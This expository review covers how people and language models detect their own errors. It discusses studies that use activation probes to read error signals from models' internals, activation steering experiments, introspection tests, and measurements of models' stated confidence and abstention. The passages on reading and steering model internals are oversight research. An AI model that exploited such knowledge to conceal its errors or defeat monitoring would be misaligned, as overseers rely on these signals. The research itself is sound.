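Pressing the wrong key or saying the wrong colour is a slip, an action the person did not intend. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished slips from mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the plan is wrong. Someone solving the pencil problem makes a slip if they write 364 when they meant to write 384, and a mistake if they think the 150 pencils the school handed out were a delivery and so add them.

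Carl Martin Allwood studied both in 1984 by having 16 students think aloud while they solved statistics problems. The students found about two-thirds of their errors. Allwood distinguished three ways in which they came to check their work:

- In a standard check, a student reviewed the work without having noticed anything wrong.
- In direct error-hypothesis formation, the student suddenly spotted a specific error.
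- In error suspicion, something looked odd, such as an implausibly large result, and the student went looking for the cause.

All three are spontaneous. Students can make a standard check out of habit or by choice, without seeing any sign of an error. The other two begin when a student notices something, and a student who only suspects an error still has to locate it. Allwood found that students caught errors in carrying out a method more easily than errors in choosing one, and that they became less likely to find an error as time passed.

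Reason used Allwood's study and later ones to compare how often people detect three types of error. People detected about 86% of skill-based errors, which are slips in routine actions. They detected about 73% of rule-based mistakes, such as applying a familiar method to the wrong kind of problem, and about 70% of knowledge-based mistakes, made when reasoning through something unfamiliar. These differences are modest, but the studies used laboratory tasks in which a wrong plan often leads to an odd result.

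People catch errors in carrying out actions more often than errors in diagnosis, and the difference can be much greater when a situation is ambiguous. Reason describes a study by David Woods of experienced nuclear power plant crews in simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions, but when they misdiagnosed the state of the plant, only someone with a fresh view of the situation discovered the error.

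James Reason listed three ways errors come to light: people monitor themselves, something in the environment stops them, or someone else tells them. Abigail Sellen, who collected people's reports of everyday errors, distinguished three things people can notice for themselves. They may notice the wrong action itself, as when a typist feels a finger hit the wrong key. They may notice an unexpected outcome, such as cold coffee from a machine they forgot to switch on. Or they may notice a constraint that stops them from continuing, such as a door that won't open with the wrong key.

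To notice a wrong action, people need a correct intention to compare it with. Someone who slips usually still has that intention, but someone who follows a mistaken plan does exactly what they meant to do, so they see no mismatch. They have to wait until something goes wrong or a constraint stops them, and they may explain away an ambiguous outcome. This is one reason people use checklists and have someone else check their work.

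### Errors in one's own writing

Knowing what they meant to say should help writers notice mistakes, but it may also lead them to read what they meant instead of what is there. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton (1993) had students proofread essays and found that they missed more errors in their own than in essays by others. Daneman and Stainton attributed this to the writers' extreme familiarity with the text, which made the words too predictable. Elsa Bartlett (1982) had found that children also missed more problems in their own writing, especially ambiguous references. A child who writes "he" knows which boy it means, and so may not see that a reader can't tell.

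Familiarity with a text can help people proofread it. In experiments by Betty Ann Levy in the 1980s, people who had already read a text found more of its errors, perhaps because understanding it took less effort. When familiarity makes proofreading worse, it is therefore probably because people know the text so well that they hardly need to look at the words, or because they know things that the text leaves out.

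Whether writers notice mistakes when they reread also depends on why they are rereading. Leijten, De Maeyer and Van Waes (2011), in *Coordinating sentence composition with error correction*, cite earlier research suggesting that writers who reread in order to continue use the text's overall shape as a prompt for what to write next, and don't really evaluate whether the text is correct.

Leijten and colleagues gave 60 students the beginnings of sentences, some with planted errors, and asked them to correct the errors and finish the sentences. The students corrected large errors more accurately than small ones. Among small errors, they did better with those that produced a non-word, such as "streert" for "street", than with those that produced a real word, such as "drained" for "rained". A non-word looks wrong by itself, but a reader has to understand the sentence to see that "drained" is an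 error. Because the students were correcting prepared text, the results don't show whether writers are worse at noticing their own errors.

### Does confidence use the same evidence as the decision?

People can notice that an answer they gave is probably wrong only if they have a reason to doubt it that didn't stop them from giving it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three mathematical models of where that reason could come from. A language model's confidence could likewise depend on whatever produced the answer or on some further signal.

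In the simplest first-order model, the decision and the confidence use exactly the same evidence. Suppose a person has to say whether some dots are drifting left or right. The true direction d is −1 for left and +1 for right, and the person's evidence is a single noisy number X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ. The person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. If the two directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are drifting right is

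P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)).

With σ = 1 and X = 0.3, the person answers "right" with 65% confidence. If X were −0.3, the probability of "right" would be 35%, so the person would answer "left", again with 65% confidence. Confidence in the chosen answer can never fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed the choice. A person who worked this way could be unsure of an answer but could never conclude that it was probably wrong.

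In a post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer, like Rabbitt's late votes. Suppose a person answers "right" based on X = 0.3, and then a second, equally reliable sample comes in at −1.2. The total is now −0.9, and the formula gives only a 14% probability that "right" was correct, so the person can now tell that the answer was probably wrong.

In a second-order model, a person bases their decision on one sample of evidence and their confidence on another. The two samples are usually correlated but not identical. The person can't observe the first sample directly, so they infer what it probably was from the answer they gave, much as they might when judging someone else's answer.

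Suppose both samples have σ = 1 and independent noise, and the person answers correctly 84% of the time. They have just answered "left", but the sample that informs their confidence is +1.5. That sample alone would imply a 95% chance that the dots are drifting right, or odds of about 20 to 1. But the answer "left" is also evidence, because the person is usually right. It multiplies the odds by 0.16/0.84, reducing them to about 3.8 to 1. The person therefore has only 21% confidence in "left" and can tell that it was probably an error.

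Noticing one's own errors rules out the simplest first-order model, but it doesn't by itself show that people use separate samples, because late evidence would also explain it. The second-order model differs in that a person's own action informs their confidence, so it predicts that confidence ratings given after answering should separate right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before.

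Fleming and Daw found support for this in another group's experiment, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. People who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their correct decisions from their incorrect ones than people who rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. The extra time to think might also have helped, so the result fits the second-order model but doesn't prove it. The hidden-letter errors that Dumsky and colleagues studied also fit the model. People could get no further evidence about the hidden letter, so they had to work out from the key they had pressed that their response was wrong.

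A second sample is most useful when it is accurate and its noise differs from that of the first. Fleming and Daw simulated people who were right about 84% of the time and varied the sample that informed their confidence. The simulated people detected the most errors when that sample was precise. They detected none once it became identical to the sample behind the decision, because the noise that caused a wrong decision also made that decision look right.

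## Does a model carry a signal that it has gone wrong?

A model can catch its own error unaided only if the error leaves a trace inside the model. Researchers can look for that trace in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes at each token, without asking the model anything.

### How a probe is trained and tested

At a single layer and token, Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations. To train a probe, researchers record the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a formula that predicts the label. The usual choice is logistic regression:

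P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the probe would give the answer a 69% chance of being wrong.

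A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of examples perfectly by chance, so researchers test it on examples it wasn't trained on. A probe that passes may still have learned to detect something other than errors. Models make more errors on hard problems, so a probe that detects hard problems will predict errors without detecting any particular mistake. A powerful probe might also compute the right answer itself from the numbers in the question.

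A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers supplied the labels, and training found whatever combination of activations matched them best. The rest of the network may be insensitive to that combination. Similarly, a teacher might predict which sums are wrong from shaky handwriting, although no pupil checks a sum by looking at their handwriting. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

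### Before the wrong sum appears

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan gave three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used probes to read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. They balanced the 800 additions between those Gemma got right and those it got wrong, and kept 30% for testing. The probes predicted only the first digit of the sum, where most of Gemma's errors were.

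The best probes identified the digit Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and when trained on the correct digit instead, they were right over 90% of the time. Most of the detectors that predicted whether the two digits would match were also more than 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma's state at the equals sign therefore often contains information about the right digit even when Gemma writes a wrong one.

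Sun and colleagues looked at an early layer to see whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the digits of the two numbers there with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could recover the sum only from much later layers. A probe that did its own addition should have recovered the sum from the early layer too, unless early layers hold the digits in a form that is hard to add. The researchers cautiously conclude that the later layers contain partial and noisy information about the right answer.

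The detectors also worked on word problems. The researchers adapted GSM8K problems that needed only addition and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves.

One detector then flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, Gemma fixed 21 of the 178, which is the 11.8% mentioned earlier, and left all 22 correct steps alone. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it fixed only 16 and spoiled one correct step. Checks like this do more good than harm, although 22 correct steps are too few to show that Gemma would rarely spoil one.

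Gemma fixed few errors, even though its activations often contained the right digit. Redoing a step puts almost the same sum through the same network, so whatever kept the right digit out of the first answer probably kept it out of the second.

### An error, or just a hard problem?

Difficulty is a bigger worry with longer solutions. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the final state of models' solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. For four other models, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

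Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by collecting five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores (0.48 against 0.28 on average). In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was small (0.50 against 0.45). In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, but that comparison covered only 14 problems.

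The probe was also poor at choosing between solutions. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, at least one was right for 88% of the problems. Picking the solution with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, against 56% for picking at random and 75% for a majority vote. We would expect a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 to do much better if it mainly detected wrong reasoning. Much of its AUROC probably came from detecting hard problems, which doesn't help with choosing between solutions to the same problem.

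The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 using only the first step of a solution, about the same as it reached using the whole solution on the same problems. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed. But the first step may contain no mistake, and the same result would appear if the model's state simply reflected the difficulty of the problem. In that case, the signal would be more like a feeling of knowing than an error signal.

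Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct the reasoning by changing the activations. Removing the probe's error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Blending in activations from a correct solution usually lowered accuracy, in one case to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly found that pushing a model's activations along a probe's error direction had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction.

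These experiments are good evidence that such probes can't be used to correct the reasoning, but weaker evidence that models don't use the signal. A signal could lead a model to doubt or recheck a step without improving the calculation, just as a person can know that a sum is wrong and still be unable to do it. And blending activations from two different solutions may garble the text whether or not the model uses an error signal.

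An outside observer can use at least one kind of correctness signal to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe on models' activations to judge their intermediate answers, and stopped the reasoning when the probe judged an answer correct. This saved 24% of the tokens without lowering performance. Without this intervention, the models kept reasoning after reaching answers that the probe judged correct.

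### A judgment at the line break

A study by Kumaran and colleagues comes closer to showing that a model uses its own evaluation. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged its answers, and could then change them. The researchers read its activations at the line break after the answer, before the request to judge it. They call this position PANL, for "post-answer newline".

The study applies Fleming and Daw's distinction between first-order and second-order confidence to language models. The first-order signal is the probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Gemma always wrote the most probable token, so Kumaran and colleagues argue that these probabilities alone could never indicate that the answer was wrong. This claim is slightly too strong. A trivia question has many possible answers, so even the most probable one may have a probability of only 10%, and a model could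 learn to reject answers like that.

The measurements make a better case. Token probabilities were about as good as stated confidence at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74). But they said almost nothing about which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject:

| What is predicted, among wrong answers | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Probe at PANL |
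|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma judges the answer wrong | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma changes the answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The probe in the first row learned to predict Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Its score correlated 0.91 with how strongly Gemma went on to favour Y over N, but only 0.46 with correctness. Gemma's verdict is therefore largely settled by the line break, and it is often mistaken, since Gemma accepts about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Gemma's activations still carry information about some of these accepted errors. Gemma later changed 27% of them, and a probe at PANL could predict which ones (AUROC 0.87).

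Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the verdict probe's predictions. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma knew the answer, then trained a second probe to predict that estimate. The two probes used almost unrelated combinations of activations.

Predicting which errors Gemma could fix was much harder. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had judged the first one wrong. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict helped predict which new answers would be right. The probe ranked a fixable error above an unfixable one 61% of the time in Gemma, slightly better than chance, and 68% of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B.

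The probe did much better (86%) when Gemma had to say whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. But a fixability probe trained on either task scored near chance on the other. Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain clues about whether it can fix particular errors, though there is no evidence of a signal that works across tasks.

### Testing whether Gemma uses the judgment

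To test whether PANL affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma had no information about which answer it was judging. This reduced d′, a measure of how well Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones (0 means no ability), from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring PANL at a middle layer raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

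Restoring the token just after PANL, or one nine tokens later, had no effect, although probes could predict Gemma's upcoming verdict from the activations at those tokens too. The model doesn't appear to use that information at those points.

In the reverse experiment, overwriting PANL alone did not impair Gemma's ability to detect errors, but overwriting the last token of the answer removed it at some layers. At one middle layer, d′ was 0.82 after overwriting only the last token and 0.31 after overwriting PANL as well. Gemma apparently holds the judgment in both places and can detect errors without the copy at PANL. The results for Qwen were similar.

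An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment whose results are harder to explain as mere damage. The researchers took Gemma's PANL activations from a question on which it had low confidence and inserted them while it was judging a high-confidence answer. Its stated confidence fell. When they inserted activations from a high-confidence question while it was judging a low-confidence answer, its stated confidence rose. Swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence changed it much less.

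### Noticing an error without giving a verdict

A model may register an error and still be unable to say whether the work is correct. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes these two abilities as perception and verbalization. Most of its evidence comes from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

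The project began with a test, planned in advance, in which a small Qwen model showed no ability to tell good solutions from bad ones on 51 competition problems that it couldn't solve. Follow-up measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters compared the probability that a model assigned to the final answer after correct reasoning and after corrupted reasoning. These seemed to confirm the first result.

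*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, which describes the same tests, explains that the follow-up was flawed because the corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer. In the pencil problem, this would be like changing 384 to 364 in the working but leaving "the answer is 234" at the end. A model could copy 234 in either case, so the measurement couldn't show whether it had used the working at all.

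The corrected tests gave different results. One measured surprise, or how improbable each token was to the model, and found a signal at the corrupted step on every problem. Another asked the model for an explicit yes-or-no verdict. The verdicts of all the Qwen models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 separated correct from corrupted solutions, but those of the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 barely did.

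The researchers then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five minutes on 1,000 examples of yes/no verdicts. Its score for separating the two kinds of solution rose from zero to 2.67. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. Of the four links from error to repair, it probably already had the signal but lacked the read-out, a way to turn that signal into a verdict. Llama may also have learned to spot the kind of corruption used in the examples, which would be less useful on natural errors.

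"Perception" may also overstate what is only surprise. An odd spelling or an unusual method can be surprising without being wrong. Surprise should also be a much weaker guide to a model's own errors than to planted ones, because the model assigned its own errors enough probability to write them.

### Watching the work or rereading it

Typists get feedback from their fingers, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* points out that, if the preceding text is the same, the model's state at the line break after an answer is exactly the same whether the model generated the answer or was given it as text.

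In the trivia experiments, Gemma read its answer back in a new prompt, so it may have judged the answer just as it would judge anyone's. It also rejected many wrong answers that were written by GPT-4o and presented as a candidate's. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted its verdicts about obviously wrong answers from GPT-4o fairly well (AUROC 0.84).

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether rereading is enough for a model to notice that it has gone wrong. While Llama 3.3 70B was writing, they added a pattern associated with an unrelated topic to its activations. The model drifted off topic, but occasionally it stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. This looks like a model noticing interference with its own processing.

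The researchers prefilled the same model's reply with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of these off-topic replies, this time without the disturbance. If the restarts had depended on sensing the disturbance, removing it should have made them rarer.

| | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model still disturbed | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Undisturbed model given the same text | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |

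The restarts became more common. Reading off-topic text already on the page was enough to trigger one, so they are not evidence of a separate internal monitor. The disturbance may also have made it harder for the model to read its own text properly. The test doesn't rule out internal monitoring in other cases. Text about an unrelated subject is also far easier to recognise as wrong than a multiplication error.

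There is some evidence that models use more than the finished text when judging their own output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word was an accident. But when the researchers inserted a representation of the word into the model's activations from before the reply, the model more often answered that the word was intentional. Inserting the same representation after the reply had no such effect. The text was the same each time, so the model's answer must also have depended on its earlier internal state.

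In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied when this comparison happens. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The model has usually settled on a topic before it replies to a request such as "Think of a food", and its activations at the user's message reflect that choice. Replacing those activations with ones from a request about haggis could make the model report that someone else had written the start of an answer it had freely chosen itself.

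The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the report. The model evidently compares the text with its stored intention when it has to report, not continuously as it writes. Its predictions about what comes next also automatically become less certain when it processes text it wouldn't have written. G. and Lindsey found that this reaction depends on a different mechanism from the explicit report.

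Comparison with an intention and the automatic reaction to surprise can both expose a word that someone else has inserted, or an improbable word that the model has picked by chance, since models often choose tokens partly at random. These are the model's equivalent of slips. Neither mechanism is well suited to catching a model's ordinary errors. If a model writes that 16 × 24 is 364 because that was the most probable continuation, the text matches the intention and isn't surprising. To find the error, the model has to do the multiplication again and get a different result.

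## Does a model's stated confidence track its errors, and does the model act on it?

Researchers can look for an error signal in a model's activations, but users see only what the model writes. Stated confidence helps a model correct its errors only if the model states lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones (monitoring) and acts on the difference (control).

### How people decide which answers to give

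Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, tested both monitoring and control in the same people. They had 71 students take the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could skip questions. Students won one shekel for each right answer and lost either one or ten shekels for each wrong answer, depending on their group.

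In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person thinks of the best answer they can, estimates the probability P that it is right, and gives the answer only if P reaches a threshold. The threshold should depend on the stakes. A student who could win one shekel or lose ten comes out ahead on average only if

P − 10(1 − P) > 0,

which requires P to be above 10/11, or about 91%. With equal stakes, P only has to be above 50%.

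This rule matched 92% of the students' decisions. Their estimated thresholds averaged 61% with equal stakes and 84% with the heavy penalty, so they required more confidence when errors were penalized more.

Skipping questions made the students' answers more accurate but reduced the number of questions they got right. When they had to answer every question without a list of options, they got 47% right. When they could skip questions at equal stakes, 76% of their answers were right, but those right answers covered only 38% of the questions. Someone whose confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones could avoid this loss by withholding only the wrong ones.

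When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, raising the threshold for answering loses more right answers for each further gain in accuracy. Suppose a person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they answer only when it is at least t. Their accuracy on the questions they answer is (1 + t)/2, and they answer (1 − t²)/2 of all questions correctly. Raising t from 0 to 0.5 improves accuracy from 50% to 75% but loses a quarter of the right answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 improves accuracy to 95% but loses about four-fifths of them.

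In a second experiment, 30 students answered both ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They got 12% of the deceptive questions right, but their average confidence in their answers to them was 32%. Koriat and Goldsmith's correlations imply that when a student gave different confidence ratings to a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer got the higher rating about 95% of the time on ordinary questions but only 63% of the time on deceptive ones.

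The students relied on their confidence anyway. When they gave one answer, withheld another, and were not equally confident in both, the answer they gave was the more confident one about 94% of the time on deceptive questions and nearly 98% of the time on ordinary ones. Someone who insists on a wrong answer may therefore have good control over which answers they give but poor information about which are right, and the same could be true of a model.

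### Confidence in whole answers

In a 2022 study, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models answer questions and then asked them whether each answer was true. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false". Steyvers and Peters cite this study as evidence that models can often tell which questions they will get right, and that larger models tend to be better at it.

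Cao and colleagues tested nine recent models on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model rated its chance of success from 0 to 1 without being allowed to calculate anything. It rated its answer afterwards. The table shows how informative the later ratings were for eight of the models. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect.

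| Model | AUROC after answering | Calibration error after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Trinity | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

All eight models tended to give right answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones, but most were badly calibrated. The exact scores are uncertain, especially for Trinity, which solved only 4 of the 100 problems. Comparing calibration also favours accurate models, because a model that always claims to be sure is less overconfident if it is usually right. Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest calibration error and was also the most accurate of the nine, at 58%.

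### Confidence at each step

If a model rates its confidence only after finishing an answer, the rating comes too late to stop an early mistake from affecting later steps. Theron therefore examined whether a model's confidence falls at the step where it goes wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 each attempted 400 to 550 mathematics problems eight times. After every step, the models rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far.

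Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so the errors came on problems it could solve. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the ratings. On solutions that people had annotated, it found the exact step in 85% of those with an error and correctly identified 97% of the others as error-free. Theron ended up with 2,017 solutions containing an error.

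| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the first error that everything so far was right | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors at which confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of confidence, all steps together | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
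| AUROC of the step's position alone | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| AUROC of confidence, same position only | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The models were almost as confident when making their first mistake as they were in solutions without mistakes. Llama's confidence dropped noticeably at 8.7% of its first errors, the highest rate among the models, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

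The last two rows address how a step's position can confound this kind of measurement. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so off-track steps are mostly late ones. Rating later steps as more likely to be off track, without using their content, gives an AUROC of about 0.7, which is higher than that of any model's ratings.

A model could therefore seem to detect errors just by becoming less confident with each step. Suppose it rates its first four steps 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, whatever it writes. It solves one four-step problem correctly and goes wrong at the third step of another. Pairing each of the six on-track steps with each of the two off-track steps gives 12 pairs. The on-track step has the higher rating in nine pairs, the same rating in two and a lower one in the last. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 1)/12, or 0.83. But if we compare only steps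 at the same position, the ratings always tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

When Theron compared steps at the same position, the models' AUROCs were between 0.500 and 0.561. Llama's fell from 0.600 to 0.561, so part of its apparent skill had come from position.

The models' confidence ratings were also inconsistent across steps. A model that is 95% sure of each of five steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only 0.95⁵, or 77%, sure that all five are right. But the models' confidence in all the steps so far was within half a point of their confidence in the latest step.

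### Rating the problem or checking the work

Like a probe, a model's stated confidence can predict errors just by reflecting how hard a problem is, even if the model never checks its work. Such confidence is informative about whole answers but nearly useless for judging single steps. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it always states 90% confidence on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. But its AUROC within any one problem is 0.5, because it gives the same rating to every attempt at that problem and every step of each attempt.

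The results of Cao and colleagues fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.82 before it started solving and 0.74 afterwards, so having an answer to inspect didn't help. When Sonnet 4.6 attempted problems repeatedly, its confidence varied far more between problems (a standard deviation of 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). Confidence was useful for deciding which problems needed another attempt, but not for choosing the best attempt.

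Theron's selection of problems removed many of the differences in difficulty that make confidence look informative. Using the lowest rating in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong still gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.55, so the near-chance results don't come only from asking about single steps.

Model size and timing may also matter. Theron's models are small, and Theron didn't have them judge the same steps later in a separate prompt, so we can't tell whether they were unable to recognise the errors or only failed to do so while writing. The models may also have had an internal signal that their ratings didn't reflect, a gap that Yuan and colleagues found with a probe.

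### Doubt from outside

To find out whether models would act on a low rating if they had one, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, inserted a rating and let the model continue. Each inserted rating replaced both of the model's own, and Theron did the same after sound steps. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer:

| Model | Wrong step, rated 95% | Wrong step, rated 10% | Sound step, rated 95% | Sound step, rated 10% |
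|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

After a wrong step, the models made corrections more often when the rating was 10% than when it was 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The two ratings had the same format, so the models must have responded to the number and not just to the interruption. Phi-4's gain is the least certain because it comes from only 25 flawed solutions.

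The low rating also made the models abandon sound work. In some prompts, Theron instructed the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever their confidence that everything was right fell below 50%. With this rule and a rating of 10%, Qwen corrected 38.0% of its flawed solutions and Llama corrected 32.5%. But the rule also caused the 22.8-point loss on Llama's sound steps mentioned earlier.

Under this rule, a rating of 10% made Llama backtrack about 92% of the time, whether the step was wrong or sound. In this experiment, Llama controlled its reasoning using ratings that someone else had supplied, much as the students acted on misleading confidence.

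Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is detecting errors rather than responding to doubt. But even when the inserted text stated outright that the step contained an error, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time, although each had solved the same problems in other attempts.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

Cao and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to control how much reasoning they write. If they did, we would expect them to write more when they were unsure. The researchers split each model's problems into low, medium and high confidence and found no consistent pattern. When they were confident, several open models wrote more, while Anthropic's models often wrote less.

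The title of Cao and colleagues' paper says that models "do not act on" what they know. That is too strong for the Anthropic models, which write less when they are confident, as a model with good control would. But length is ambiguous evidence, because hard problems may need more steps whether or not the model monitors itself, and a rating given after the answer can't have guided the reasoning before it. The evidence that models lack a common strategy is stronger than the evidence that none of them uses its confidence. Cao and colleagues also built an external controller that used the ratings to decide when to retry, which raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy.

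When models can decline to answer, their confidence predicts whether they do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B answered or abstained on 1,000 questions. It abstained more often when its confidence was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%. This point resembles the threshold in Koriat and Goldsmith's model, although Gemma shifted fairly gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose.

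Another part of the study gave Gemma an explicit confidence threshold for answering. Gemma responded to the threshold but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. If the threshold rose by 10 points, Gemma needed about 15 more points of confidence to be as willing to answer as before.

Cacioli based the choice to keep or withdraw an answer on Koriat and Goldsmith's method. It is part of the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, a set of 524 questions covering six areas, such as learning, attention and social understanding. Models could also bet on most of their answers. The main score is

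P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

For example, a model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points, while a model that withdraws both at the same rate scores 0.

Of the 20 models, eight averaged at least 15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.4), Claude Haiku 4.5 (31.6) and Qwen Coder 480B (31.2). Their scores varied widely between areas. Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points on learning and 93 on a quantity comparison task.

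The battery also included six trick questions about made-up words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer. These questions seem to have misled the models as the deceptive questions misled the students, by making wrong answers look safe.

Accuracy and selective withdrawal were almost uncorrelated across models (r = 0.16), although Cacioli describes the two rankings as "largely inverted". GLM-5, for instance, ranked first for accuracy and ninth for withdrawal. Cacioli asked each question only once, and about half of the models would change groups if the cut-offs between groups moved by 5 points.

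Another task tested whether models regulate their choices before answering. A model could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But the result may not show a failure to regulate. Even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, taking it would earn more on average only when the model had less than a 50% chance of being right without it. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the best choice.

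### Using confidence without reporting it

A model can produce a plausible confidence rating by imitating how people talk about similar questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem with two games in which models had to use self-knowledge but were never asked to report it.

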